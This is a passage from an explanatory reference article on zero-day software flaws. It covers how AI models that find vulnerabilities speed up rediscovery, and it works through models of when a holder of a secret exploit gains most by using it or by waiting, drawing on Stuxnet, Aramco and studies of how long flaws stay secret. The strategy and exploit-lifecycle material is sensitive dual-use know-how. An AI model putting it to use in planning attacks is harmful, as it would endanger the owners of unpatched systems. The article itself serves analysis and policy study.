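# How the Spread of AI Capabilities Changes the Incentive to Use or Hold Secret Advantages

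## Advantages that work only while they are secret

Some advantages in a conflict last only as long as the other side does not know about them. An army that reads its enemy's coded messages loses that ability once the enemy finds out and changes the code. The standard modern example is the zero-day vulnerability, or zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix because those who could fix it do not know about it. Intelligence services, companies and criminal groups look for such flaws. Whoever finds one can use it now and risk exposing it, or save it for a more important occasion and risk someone else finding it in the meantime. Artificial intelligence affects that choice because AI models have become good at finding software flaws, and a great many people can run them.

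### From flaw to exploit

Large programs contain mistakes. Most cause a crash or a wrong figure on a screen, but a few, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make the program do something its owner never allowed. In a typical case, the program writes incoming data past the end of the memory reserved for it, so an attacker who shapes the data carefully can overwrite values that control the program. Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the flaws involved in the zero-day attacks of 2025, according to Google's review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026). Other flaws are simpler, such as a web page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the operating system as a command.

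An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of it. One flaw is often not enough, because phones and browsers put several barriers between an outsider and anything valuable. Some of the attacks that Charrier and colleagues examined strung together three or more flaws.

They also obtained an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance that combined a secret flaw with two known ones. The first flaw gave the attacker an administrator's session, the second let the attacker run commands, and the third gave full control of the device. SonicWall had already fixed the first two, one of them in March 2024 without public notice. Only the third was a zero-day, and a remote attacker could not use it by itself. A secret flaw can therefore become useless while it is still secret, if its holder needs targets that haven't installed fixes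 for other flaws.

### The life of one flaw

CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

Suppose a company sells a gateway, a device that connects employees at home to the office network, and 50,000 organisations own one. A software release in January contains a memory error in the login page. Fourteen months later an engineer at a foreign intelligence service finds the error, and by May she has an exploit that can break into any gateway of that model. The service adds it to its stockpile of undisclosed vulnerabilities and exploits kept for later use. In September the service uses the exploit to break into a single ministry. Nobody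 notices, so the flaw remains a zero-day, meaning one the vendor does not know about.

The following February, a university researcher testing her own gateway finds the same error. Independently finding a vulnerability that someone else is keeping secret is called rediscovery. She reports the error to the company, where analysts confirm it, rank her report against the others in the queue and start work on a patch, a correction that customers install as an update. She and the company agree on an embargo, which means they keep the flaw from the public while the company prepares the fix.

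Definitions differ on whether the flaw is still a zero-day during these weeks. Under the strict definition it is not, because the company now knows about it. Charrier and colleagues would still count it, because they include any flaw that attackers used before a patch was public. Whichever definition is used, the intelligence service's exploit continues to open every gateway in the world until April.

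In April the company publishes the patch and an advisory. The flaw is now an n-day, which means it is publicly known or patched but still open on systems whose owners have not updated them. It also has an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the numbered public record of known flaws. An authorised body, which may be the software's own maker, assigns the number and writes a short description, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

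Attackers read advisories too, and they can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Within a week, a criminal group is breaking into gateways that nobody has updated. CISA then adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). To list a flaw, CISA requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of a real attack through it, and a clear remedy. A failed attack counts, even one on a decoy machine, but a researcher's demonstration does not. US civilian federal agencies must fix every flaw in the catalogue by a set deadline, while for everyone else the fixes are only recommended.

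By summer most owners have installed the patch. Some have not, perhaps because the person who looked after the gateway has left, or because an update would stop a production line. The last unpatched gateway goes to the scrapyard six years later, which leaves the n-day with no targets.

The exploit was most useful to the service in the eleven months between May and the patch, when it worked on every gateway, including those of careful owners, and no defender knew what to look for. After the patch, it worked only on neglected machines, and other attackers were using it too. Real attacks can spread as quickly as in this invented case. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) described a flaw in BeyondTrust software that one group of attackers was exploiting within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups had joined by the seventh day.

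How much a patch limits attackers depends on whether the affected product gets updated. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, distinguishes easily patched systems, such as phones, browsers and large internet services, from industrial equipment and household devices that rarely or never receive updates. A publicly known vulnerability (an n-day) may be nearly as useful to an attacker as a secret one (a zero-day) if the target is a controller that is never updated.

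### Who holds such secrets

Outsiders can't inspect a stockpile of secret flaws, so the evidence about who holds them comes from flaws that have already been used. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They linked 42 of the 90 to a type of user. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) attributes 18 of these to commercial spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, counting both firm and likely cases. Financially motivated criminals account for the other nine.

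It was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to states. The lead is narrow, at 15 to 12 on firm attributions alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026), and the users of 48 zero-days remain unknown. The two categories also overlap. Clement Lecigne, who co-wrote the Google review, told The Record that most of the vendors his team follows "primarily sell to nation-states". Governments that paid vendors were probably behind a good part of the 18 zero-days attributed to vendors.

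Espionage groups mostly want to get into an organisation's network and stay there. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to them were in security appliances and in "edge devices" such as routers, which sit where a network meets the internet and usually lack the monitoring software that runs on office computers. Chinese groups used at least ten zero-days in 2025, more than any other state's groups. Charrier and colleagues also describe a campaign, which they attribute to Chinese operators, that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. Attackers who steal a product's source code can search it for further flaws, so using one zero-day may help them find others.

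Spyware vendors sell access to particular people's phones, so their zero-days are in mobile systems and browsers. A vendor's income depends on an exploit working for many customers in turn. Each use risks exposing the exploit, which gives the vendor a reason to conceal it that a one-time user would not have.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, point out that stolen credit card data brings in about the same whenever the thief takes it, so a criminal gains nothing by waiting and does best to use a flaw at once and for as long as it works. States have more reason to wait, because a few rare events in international affairs matter far more than the rest, and a flaw saved for one of them may be worth as much as many flaws used in quiet years. The best-known criminal case of 2025 fits the criminal pattern. A group using the extortion brand Clop broke into companies through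 flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite from 9 August, and possibly from July, weeks before a patch existed. It sent its demands to executives in late September, when it already had the data and could accept the flaw becoming known.

These figures cover only secret flaws that someone used and someone else then caught, and all 90 now have patches. They exclude flaws that sit unused in a stockpile and attacks that nobody detected. Even a fall in the numbers is hard to interpret. Browser flaws dropped below 10% of the total in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to safer browsers and partly to attackers who have learned to hide better. The review is decent evidence about who uses zero-days and on what, but very weak evidence about how many anyone is holding.

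### Ciphers, double agents and tanks

Using a secret advantage can destroy it, a problem much older than software. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as the same kind of resource. Each can surprise an opponent, but doing so usually puts the resource at risk.

During the Second World War, Britain ran captured German spies as double agents. Berlin might never believe an agent again after he told it a major lie, so his handlers had to decide which lie was worth losing his credibility. Waiting was also risky, because the Germans might find him out before he told it. British codebreakers had a similar worry about Ultra, the intelligence they got from German ciphers, because acting on a message could reveal that the British had read it. Axelrod's notes record a dispute over whether the British let the bombing of Coventry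 go ahead to protect Ultra. The writer Anthony Cave Brown held that they did, and the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disagreed.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish clandestine capabilities, which may stop working altogether once an opponent learns about them, from weapons such as a new tank or missile, which still work after they are discovered. Their main example is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept the tracking secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter submarines. A spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

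In all these cases, exposure does damage only if the opponent responds, and some responses are slower or more expensive than others. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio, revealing that it could listen in. Green and Long suggest that it could take this risk because new procedures and encryption would have been expensive and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an overhaul. Stealth aircraft are an intermediate case. Moscow knew they existed, yet in 1988 the CIA saw no sign of a Soviet system that could counter them.

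A zero-day in a phone or a browser loses most of its value soon after it is discovered, because the maker writes one patch and sends it to every customer, often within weeks. A flaw in a factory controller keeps more of its value after discovery.

Software flaws are also unusual in a way that matters more here, because people outside the conflict can find them. A double agent mainly risks discovery by the enemy, but a zero-day sits in a commercial product that millions of people own. Anyone who studies the product can find the flaw, including the maker's own testers, a student or a third country's intelligence service, even if they don't know that a conflict exists. The safety of the secret therefore depends on how hard the flaw is for all of them to find.

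### When more people can find the same secret

Capability diffusion is the growth in the number of actors who can find the same secret. It threatens even a secret that its holder has never used or shown to anybody. The term does not cover the spread of access to existing exploits. When a spyware vendor signs another government as a customer, that government can use an exploit but has not learned to find the flaw behind it.

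AI has made this growth fast. deSouza (2026) notes in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that general-purpose models can excel at finding vulnerabilities without being built for the task. Schneier and Raghavan were writing about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it could find flaws and turn them into working exploits without an expert's guidance. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. They had planned to use it on a mass scale, but mistakes in their code probably hindered them. Google found the exploit and told the software's maker, which issued a patch, so the group most likely lost its secret before gaining much from it.

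How long a secret exploit remains useful depends on who else finds the flaw. If the software's maker finds it, or hears of it from a researcher, the maker issues a patch and every holder loses the advantage. If another attacker finds it, the original holder's exploit still works, but how long it lasts now also depends on whether the other attacker keeps the flaw secret. In July 2025 Google saw a criminal group and a second, apparently separate Russian group using the same zero-day in the file archiver WinRAR. However each group obtained it, neither could keep it secret on its own.

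The attack figures for 2026 are not yet evidence that secret flaws are being discovered sooner. Greig reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November, compared with 245 in all of 2025. But Google's analysts attribute the rise in their own count to n-days, which are flaws already disclosed, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and advisories than to look for unknown flaws. That shortens the time defenders have after a disclosure, but it doesn't show how long an undisclosed flaw stays secret.

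Expecting to lose a secret may still be enough to change how its holder behaves. Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that the more effort people put into finding flaws, the sooner a holder will use the ones it has. The holder might then use a flaw on an occasion it would once have let pass. A government might instead report the flaw to the maker, so that its own country's machines are patched before somebody attacks them. Or it might do neither, because no present target is worth using the exploit on, or because the same AI tools that endanger its old secrets will find it new ones.

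## When a holder should use a secret and when it should wait

A state might have one exploit that opens a rival's network. The two countries are arguing about tariffs this year and may be at war in three years, so the state has to decide whether to use the exploit now or save it. In 1979 Axelrod built a model of this choice that is small enough to work through by hand, and in 2014 he and Iliev adapted it to software exploits.

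### One secret and a die

Axelrod and Iliev divide time into periods of, say, a year. The stakes in each year, written s, measure what the holder would gain by using its secret against its target that year. The holder knows the current stakes, but it knows only how likely each level is in future years. In the simplest example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, so they are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6.

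Three more numbers describe the holder's prospects:

- Persistence, P, is the probability that the secret still works next year if the holder leaves it alone.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the secret still works next year if the holder uses it now. It is normally lower than P, because an attack gives the target something to notice.
- The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.

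The holder takes these as given and chooses a use threshold, T, which is the lowest stakes at which it will use the secret. G(T) is its average gain per use. With T = 5, the holder acts only on a 5 or a 6, or about one year in three, and G(5) = 5.5. With T = 1, it acts every year and G(1) = 3.5. A low threshold brings smaller gains more often, but the holder may no longer have the secret when a 6 comes up.

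The value of the secret, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first half covers the years in which the stakes reach the threshold. The holder collects its gain and has a chance S of still owning a secret worth V next year. The second half covers the years in which it holds back, gains nothing, and has the better chance P of keeping the secret. V appears on both sides because a secret that survives the year is back where it started, with a new roll to come. Collecting the terms gives

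V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose P is 0.9 and using the secret halves its chance of surviving, so S is 0.45. With a threshold of 3, the holder acts on four faces of the die and gains an average of 4.5 each time it acts. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 0.19 + 0.27, so V is 6.52. A threshold of 4 gives 6.37 and a threshold of 2 gives 6.32, so 3 is the best choice.

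### The cost of using it

Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by comparing all six. It is more direct to compare using the secret with waiting in a year with stakes s. Let U be the value of having lost the secret. In their model U is zero, because a holder that has lost its only secret has nothing more to gain.

Use it now: s + w[SV + (1 − S)U]

Keep it: w[PV + (1 − P)U]

Subtracting one from the other shows that the holder should use the secret when

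s > w(P − S)(V − U)

P − S is the extra risk of loss that comes from using the secret, and V − U is how much a loss would cost. The holder should act when today's gain is larger than the extra risk times the cost, discounted by a year. Axelrod and Iliev don't state the rule in this form, but it follows from their equation and reproduces their results for a secret whose stealth is half its persistence:

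| Persistence P | Stealth S | Value V | Cutoff w(P − S)V | Use threshold T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 7.69 | 3.46 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 6.52 | 2.64 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 4.87 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4.27 | 0.77 | 1 |

When P is 1.0, an unused secret lasts forever, so the holder should wait for a 4. When P is 0.4, the holder should use the secret on any roll, even a 1, because it will probably lose the secret if it waits.

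Greater stealth lowers the best threshold for using a secret, while greater persistence raises it, though both make the secret more valuable. Axelrod and Iliev also hold P at 0.8 and vary only S. The best threshold is 3 when S is 0.4 or less, 2 when S is 0.5 or 0.6, and 1 when S is 0.7 or more. When S is 0.8, which equals P, using the secret adds no risk, so there is no reason to wait.

### Three ways AI moves the threshold

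Rediscovery has the most direct effect. When more people can find the same flaw, P falls. S falls too, because a vendor that finds the flaw will patch it whether or not the holder has used it. The table accounts for this by keeping S at half of P, and the threshold still drops. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) adds that faster routine updates can disable an exploit by accident, even if nobody has noticed the flaw. In the extreme case, the holder knows the date of a coming patch, and P for the period after that date is close to zero.

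More searching does not always lower persistence, though. Axelrod and Iliev also expected it to make exploits cheaper, since supply would grow and each exploit would be worth less. When they wrote, the most valuable exploits reportedly sold for over $100,000. By 2024 the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). The two prices are for slightly different products, but prices at the top of the market plainly rose. Phone and browser makers had hardened their products, so a working exploit took longer to build. More searchers lower persistence only if their tools keep up with the defences, so AI models that are good at the search matter more than additional people searching by hand.

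The next effect is on detection, and its direction is uncertain. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that an attacker can reuse a weapon until the target has noticed the attack, found the flaw, worked out how the weapon functions, and written and installed a patch. If AI speeds up those steps, S falls and the holder should become more patient. Lohn thinks AI could equally help intruders, for instance by making their activity look more like that of genuine users. That would raise S and strengthen the case for using the secret.

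If AI improves both discovery and detection, the first lowers the cutoff and the second raises it. In the die example, detection would have to improve a great deal to offset a fairly modest loss of persistence. If rediscovery lowers P from 0.9 to 0.8, S would have to fall from 0.45 to about 0.14 to keep the cutoff at 2.64.

The remaining effect is replacement. Axelrod and Iliev's holder has one secret and, after that, nothing, whereas a real intelligence service keeps looking. The following extension of their model is this reference's own. Assume that a holder without a secret gains nothing this year but has an even chance of finding a new one, ready for use next year. Assume also that it never has more than one at a time. The value of being without a secret is then

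U = w(½V + ½U)

When w is 0.9, U is about 82% of V. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.45 as before, and no replacement, losing the secret leaves the holder worse off by 6.52. With replacement, V rises to 18.76 because the holder can expect a series of secrets instead of one, but U also rises, to 15.35, so a loss leaves the holder worse off by only 3.41. The cutoff falls to 0.9 × 0.45 × 3.41, or 1.38, and the use threshold falls from 3 to 2.

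If the holder had about a one-in-six chance each year of getting a new secret, the threshold would fall to 2. For it to fall to 1, the chance would have to be more than nine in ten. Even a small ability to replace secrets therefore lowers the threshold noticeably, but a holder should be nearly sure of getting a new secret before it uses the old one on minor matters.

Lohn describes a future close to that limit. If AI made it easy enough to find flaws and build tools, attackers could create what they needed on demand and would have less reason to keep a stockpile. U would then be almost equal to V, and the rule's cutoff would be near zero.

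How close attackers are to that point depends on what has become cheap. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish between reports of possible bugs, confirmed vulnerabilities, and chains of exploits that work against a real target. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 112 reports on the Firefox browser, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. Several hundred attempts to write exploits cost about $4,000 and produced two crude ones, which worked only in a test environment with security features removed. Later models, including Claude Mythos Preview, are considerably better at this. But a service that wants to replace a lost exploit needs one that works reliably on its chosen target and is hard to notice. Pesoli and colleagues expect such chains to remain a separate, expensive product while bug reports become cheap. Lohn adds that AI may not much speed up some slower work, such as building online accounts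 and identities that look legitimate.

Replacing a used secret could also become harder. Axelrod and Iliev thought the pool of undiscovered flaws was "ever renewable", since new versions of a program bring new mistakes. They cited more than 400 serious problems found in Firefox over three years. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 alone. The two counts may define a security problem differently, but repairs at that rate could shrink the pool if new code doesn't refill it. A holder that expects to find fewer new secrets has a lower U, and should be more careful with the ones it still has.

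### Rare emergencies and steady income

The stakes of political events are more unequal than the numbers on a die, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest changing the payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each roll is still equally likely, but the highest rolls are worth much more. With P at 0.9 and S at 0.45, the cutoff is now about 10, so the holder should act only when the stakes are 16 or 32, which is two faces of the die instead of four. If the secret survives, the holder uses it on average in year 3, compared with year 1.5 under the original payoffs.

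With the extra patience, the chance of losing the secret before using it rises from about one in twenty to one in six. The holder should accept that risk because the top two rolls are worth so much.

Card thieves have no such reason to wait, because their stakes stay the same. In the model, using a flaw next year would bring them the same gain, reduced by the discount and the risk that the flaw is gone by then, so immediate use is best whatever the values of P and S. Axelrod and Iliev put terrorists who only want to do damage in the same group. Faster rediscovery reduces how much these attackers get out of each flaw, but it does not lower their threshold for using one, since they already act immediately.

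Rivals may be saving their best exploits for a crisis, so a country that has seen only minor intrusions may underestimate what they can do. Axelrod and Iliev call it a mistake to judge one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod had warned in his 1979 paper that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. He added that better observation might increase the potential for surprise.

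### Stuxnet, Aramco and two Chinese cases

Axelrod and Iliev try the model on four episodes. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz.

Stuxnet relied on four zero-days. Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence was low, which is reasonable if the attack needed all of them. If each flaw independently has a 90% chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is only 66%. Stuxnet's stealth was high, and it went undetected for 17 months. The worm sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them at once, and it stopped the control panel from showing the change. Max Smeets, who studies military hacking at ETH Zurich, says in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that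 many Iranian scientists thought their own mistakes had caused the damage and that some lost their jobs over it.

The stakes were high too, because delaying Iran's programme was worth much more before the country could build a weapon than afterwards. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could. They probably gained about six months.

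Using one secret also made any similar secret the attackers still had less stealthy, for reasons that had little to do with the four flaws. The worm escaped from Natanz and became public, and Smeets thinks Iranian engineers would now suspect a cyberattack as soon as centrifuges malfunctioned. The model leaves out this effect because it treats each secret separately.

The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, came after Stuxnet's exposure. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the critical systems, which were on isolated networks. The company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days, so its stealth was very low, which on its own is a reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev explain the timing by the stakes, since Iran's leaders presumably felt they had to show audiences at home and abroad that they would respond. Mistakes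 in the code suggest the attackers were in a hurry.

Their next case is the Chinese army's routine spying on foreign companies, which China denies. Targets often discovered the spying, and the stakes on an ordinary day were modest, both of which were reasons to save the exploits. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the spies may have used them anyway because they expected the exploits to expire soon, or because they expected some careless targets not to notice for years.

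The last case is a trade embargo. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly halted them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then invested in other suppliers so that China could not use the same threat again. China's hold on the market would probably have lasted for years if China had not exploited it, but was bound to weaken once it did. This combination of high persistence and low stealth calls for the most patience, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early.

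These cases illustrate the model well but barely test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence, stealth and stakes after the event, partly from what the attackers did. For Chinese espionage, either of two seemingly opposite explanations would fit. In the rare-earths case, the timing did not fit the model, and they concluded that China had made a mistake. They may be right, but few attacks could contradict a model that can explain early use by low persistence, high stealth or high stakes. A proper test would require someone to estimate all three before knowing when the attack took place.

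### A rival model with losses

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that Axelrod and Iliev leave "stakes" too vague to be useful, since in a polarised political climate every situation looks like high stakes to the people in charge. They also object that the model leaves out the harm to the attacker when an attack is discovered, such as the diplomatic damage the United States suffered when Germany learned of the alleged tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

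To account for the second point, the holder adds the expected political damage from each use to the threshold. In the die example with P at 0.9, expected damage of 1 per use raises the threshold from 3 to 4.

Paulson and Griffin instead build a different model. They drop the stakes and ask at what time τ the holder should launch. Each period has a gain G for a weapon that is working and a loss L, a negative number, for one that the target has exposed. The value of launching at time τ is

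V(τ) = (wP)^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [S^(t−τ) E[G(t)] + (1 − S^(t−τ)) E[L(t)]]

where the sum runs over all periods t after τ, and E marks an expected value. The holder collects a gain at launch. In each later period it expects either a further gain, if the weapon is still hidden, or a loss.

They prove that when gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the holder should launch at once or never. With constant amounts, delay cannot bring a better opportunity. If the total value of launching is positive, waiting only discounts it and risks losing the weapon, and if the total is negative, the holder should never launch. With the numbers they choose for the Aramco attack, launching is worthwhile only if the gain per period is more than about five times the loss.

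Axelrod and Iliev reach the same result for constant stakes, but in this model an attack may also not be worth making at all. In both models, a holder should wait only if it expects a better occasion later.

Paulson and Griffin then simulate 10,000 paths over ten periods, with the gain moving randomly up or down by a fixed step each period. With small steps, the best time to launch was usually the last period. With steps ten times as large, it was usually near the beginning. They conclude that an uncertain future can explain early attacks. But they picked the best time on each path after seeing the whole path, which a real holder cannot do, so their results can differ a lot from the timing under a good policy.

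They also find that persistence hardly matters in the case of Chinese espionage. Cutting it from 0.8 to 0.2 almost never made immediate use the best choice. This result probably comes from a gap in the formula; otherwise it would seriously challenge Axelrod and Iliev. Persistence (P) reduces only the gain at the moment of launch. All the later gains count in full, even if the flaw disappeared before the launch, so in the formula a holder with a fragile secret loses very little by waiting. Multiplying the later terms by P^τ as well would close the gap, and the "at once or never" rule would still hold.

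For Stuxnet, Paulson and Griffin set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, which makes the weapon four times as likely to survive when used as when held. That could be true of software that keeps running inside a network after someone has patched the hole it came through. But these values nearly guarantee their conclusion that the attacker should launch immediately.

### Numbers nobody has, and rivals who react

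To apply either model, a holder needs P and S for a particular exploit against a particular target. Axelrod and Iliev offer rough guides. They put P close to 1, citing browser flaws, few of which were rediscovered within three years. For S, they cite a finding that zero-day attacks last 312 days on average, though that average can include only attacks that someone eventually caught.

S also varies by target. Healey (2023) argues in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* that people exaggerate how quickly a revealed exploit becomes useless. Nearly a year after the disclosure of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, roughly a quarter of downloads of that software were still vulnerable versions. A revealed exploit loses its value fastest against a single well-defended organisation, such as a ministry. An exploit aimed at thousands of ordinary companies keeps working on many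 of them. A spy targeting one ministry may therefore have good reason to wait before using a flaw, while a criminal targeting many companies has no reason to wait with the same flaw.

Without good estimates, the rule is a better guide to which way a holder should adjust than to where the threshold lies. An intelligence service can't calculate an exact cutoff, such as 2.64, but it can ask whether its exploits have become easier for others to find since last year. If they have, it should be somewhat more willing to use them.

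In both models the target is passive. In Axelrod and Iliev's, the die rolls do not depend on what the holder did last year, and no rival is making the same calculation. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge this, and so do Paulson and Griffin, who call for game-theoretic work. The die model also assumes that each roll is independent of the last, which is doubtful in a crisis, when one tense week tends to follow another. A holder that expects a dispute to get worse has more reason to wait than the model implies, and one that expects a settlement has less. If the rival has secrets of its own, each side must also consider what the other will do if it waits.

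### An exploit is only part of an attack

In the models, a secret either works or doesn't. Smeets disputes this in *A Matter of Time*, arguing that how fast a cyberweapon loses its effect depends on the type of flaw, how the attacker gets access, what the weapon does once inside, and who is attacking and defending. On this view, P and S describe a whole operation, because a holder can lose access when the target replaces a server, even if the flaw is still secret.

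Smeets suggests that this short life may help explain why states use cyberweapons to cause damage less often than they hack to spy. Under the rule, states should hold back if using the weapons is what exposes them, but should use them more if they expire quickly even when unused. Victims usually notice sabotage but not spying, so S is lower for sabotage and the threshold is higher. Smeets also argues that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers. One reason may be that a large service can replace what it loses, so its U is high.

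His other objection is that exploits get too much attention. In the interview he says a military hacking force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and he calls exploits "perhaps the least important component". He says most operations use flaws that are already public. *Exploits Were Never the Point*, an essay on wartime hacking, reports that 35% of the operations it examined succeeded without any software exploit. Attackers with such alternatives have less to lose if a zero-day is exposed, which raises U and lowers the threshold. But exploits may have played a part in most of the other operations, and a well-guarded target may offer no other way in.

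Smeets's comparison of two thefts weakens the case for waiting. Anyone with a hammer can steal a handbag from a parked car on a dark street. Stealing one from a particular moving car at two in the afternoon takes planning, information about the route and a good deal of practice. A state that saves an exploit for a war is preparing for the harder theft, because it needs a particular effect on a particular day. The operation may fail even if the flaw is still secret, so the holder should discount the expected stakes of that future occasion.

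The people who would use a secret capability can also get out of practice. Smeets notes that some military cyber commands may not operate at all in peacetime and struggle to keep their staff trained, and that a team that once managed a difficult operation might not manage it ten years later. For a unit like that, an unused capability can become less likely to work next year even if nobody else finds the flaw it exploits.

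## How long secret flaws last, and what AI does to their lifetime

In the die example, persistence (the chance that an unused secret still works next year) was an assumed number. Three studies from 2017 and 2018 allow a rough estimate for the years before language models could find flaws. The studies reached quite different results, mostly because they counted different things.

### A private collection of 207 exploits

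Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits built between 2002 and 2016 by a private group with the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so the collection probably resembles part of a government stockpile.

Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web to see whether it had become public. They counted about 40% of the flaws as dead, meaning that an outsider had disclosed the flaw, even if the outsider took it for an ordinary bug.

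Many flaws were still secret when the study ended in March 2016, so averaging only the lifetimes of those already exposed would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. They had the necessary dates for 127 exploits. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, half less than about five, and a quarter more than 9.5. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8, but calculating it required extending the curve beyond the data by assuming a constant risk of exposure.

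They also report that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. If this were the only risk, persistence would be 0.943, three quarters of the flaws would survive five years (0.943⁵ is about 0.75), and the average flaw would last 17 years. But half the flaws in this collection were dead after five years.

The mismatch probably comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated the 5.7%. They divided the period into one-year windows, worked out the share of the stockpile that died in each, and took the median. The size of the losses in the worst years doesn't affect a median, and the yearly shares varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The median fell to 0.87% with 90-day windows and to zero with 30-day ones, because in most months nothing died.

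The average lifetime of 6.9 years is a better basis for estimating persistence. If the risk is constant, persistence is e^(−1/6.9), or 0.87, with a range of 0.83 to 0.89 based on the confidence interval. A holder that relied on the 5.7% figure would have underestimated its yearly risk by more than half.

Even 0.87 is too high for most software, because it covers only flaws that somebody disclosed. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working simply because programmers rewrite the code.

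### Flaws that vanish without being found

In *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, Lohn (2018) used 87 versions of open-source software to measure how quickly programmers rewrite code. He considered two extremes: a well-hidden flaw that disappears only when someone edits the line containing it, and an obvious one that is found as soon as someone edits any part of the same file. Most real flaws should fall between the two.

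His formula for the share of code changed after n new versions is

A × (1 − e^(−λn))

where A is the share of the code that will ever change and λ is the rate at which that part changes. For lines of C++ in the Firefox browser, A is 0.777 and λ is 0.0369. For whole files, they are 0.869 and 0.302. Firefox released roughly eight versions a year in the period he studied. In one year, then, edits reach about 20% of the lines and 79% of the files, which gives a well-hidden flaw a persistence of about 0.8 and an obvious one a persistence of about 0.2.

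By the same formula, a line that has gone unedited for five years has only an 11% chance of being edited in the sixth, because much of the code that lasts that long is never edited. Lohn concludes that the longer a zero-day has been in a program, the more likely it is to remain. The die model doesn't capture this because it uses the same persistence every year. Before AI, an exploit for old, neglected code may have been one of the safest things to stockpile.

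Turnover also depends on the product. A later report by RAND, the research organisation that published Ablon and Bogart's study, found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. It estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the flaws will last.

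### Why other estimates are higher

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) uses the public records of software makers instead of a private collection. It covers 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, of which 12.7% had been reported by a second, independent party before the patch came out. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, which contributed only 57 flaws.

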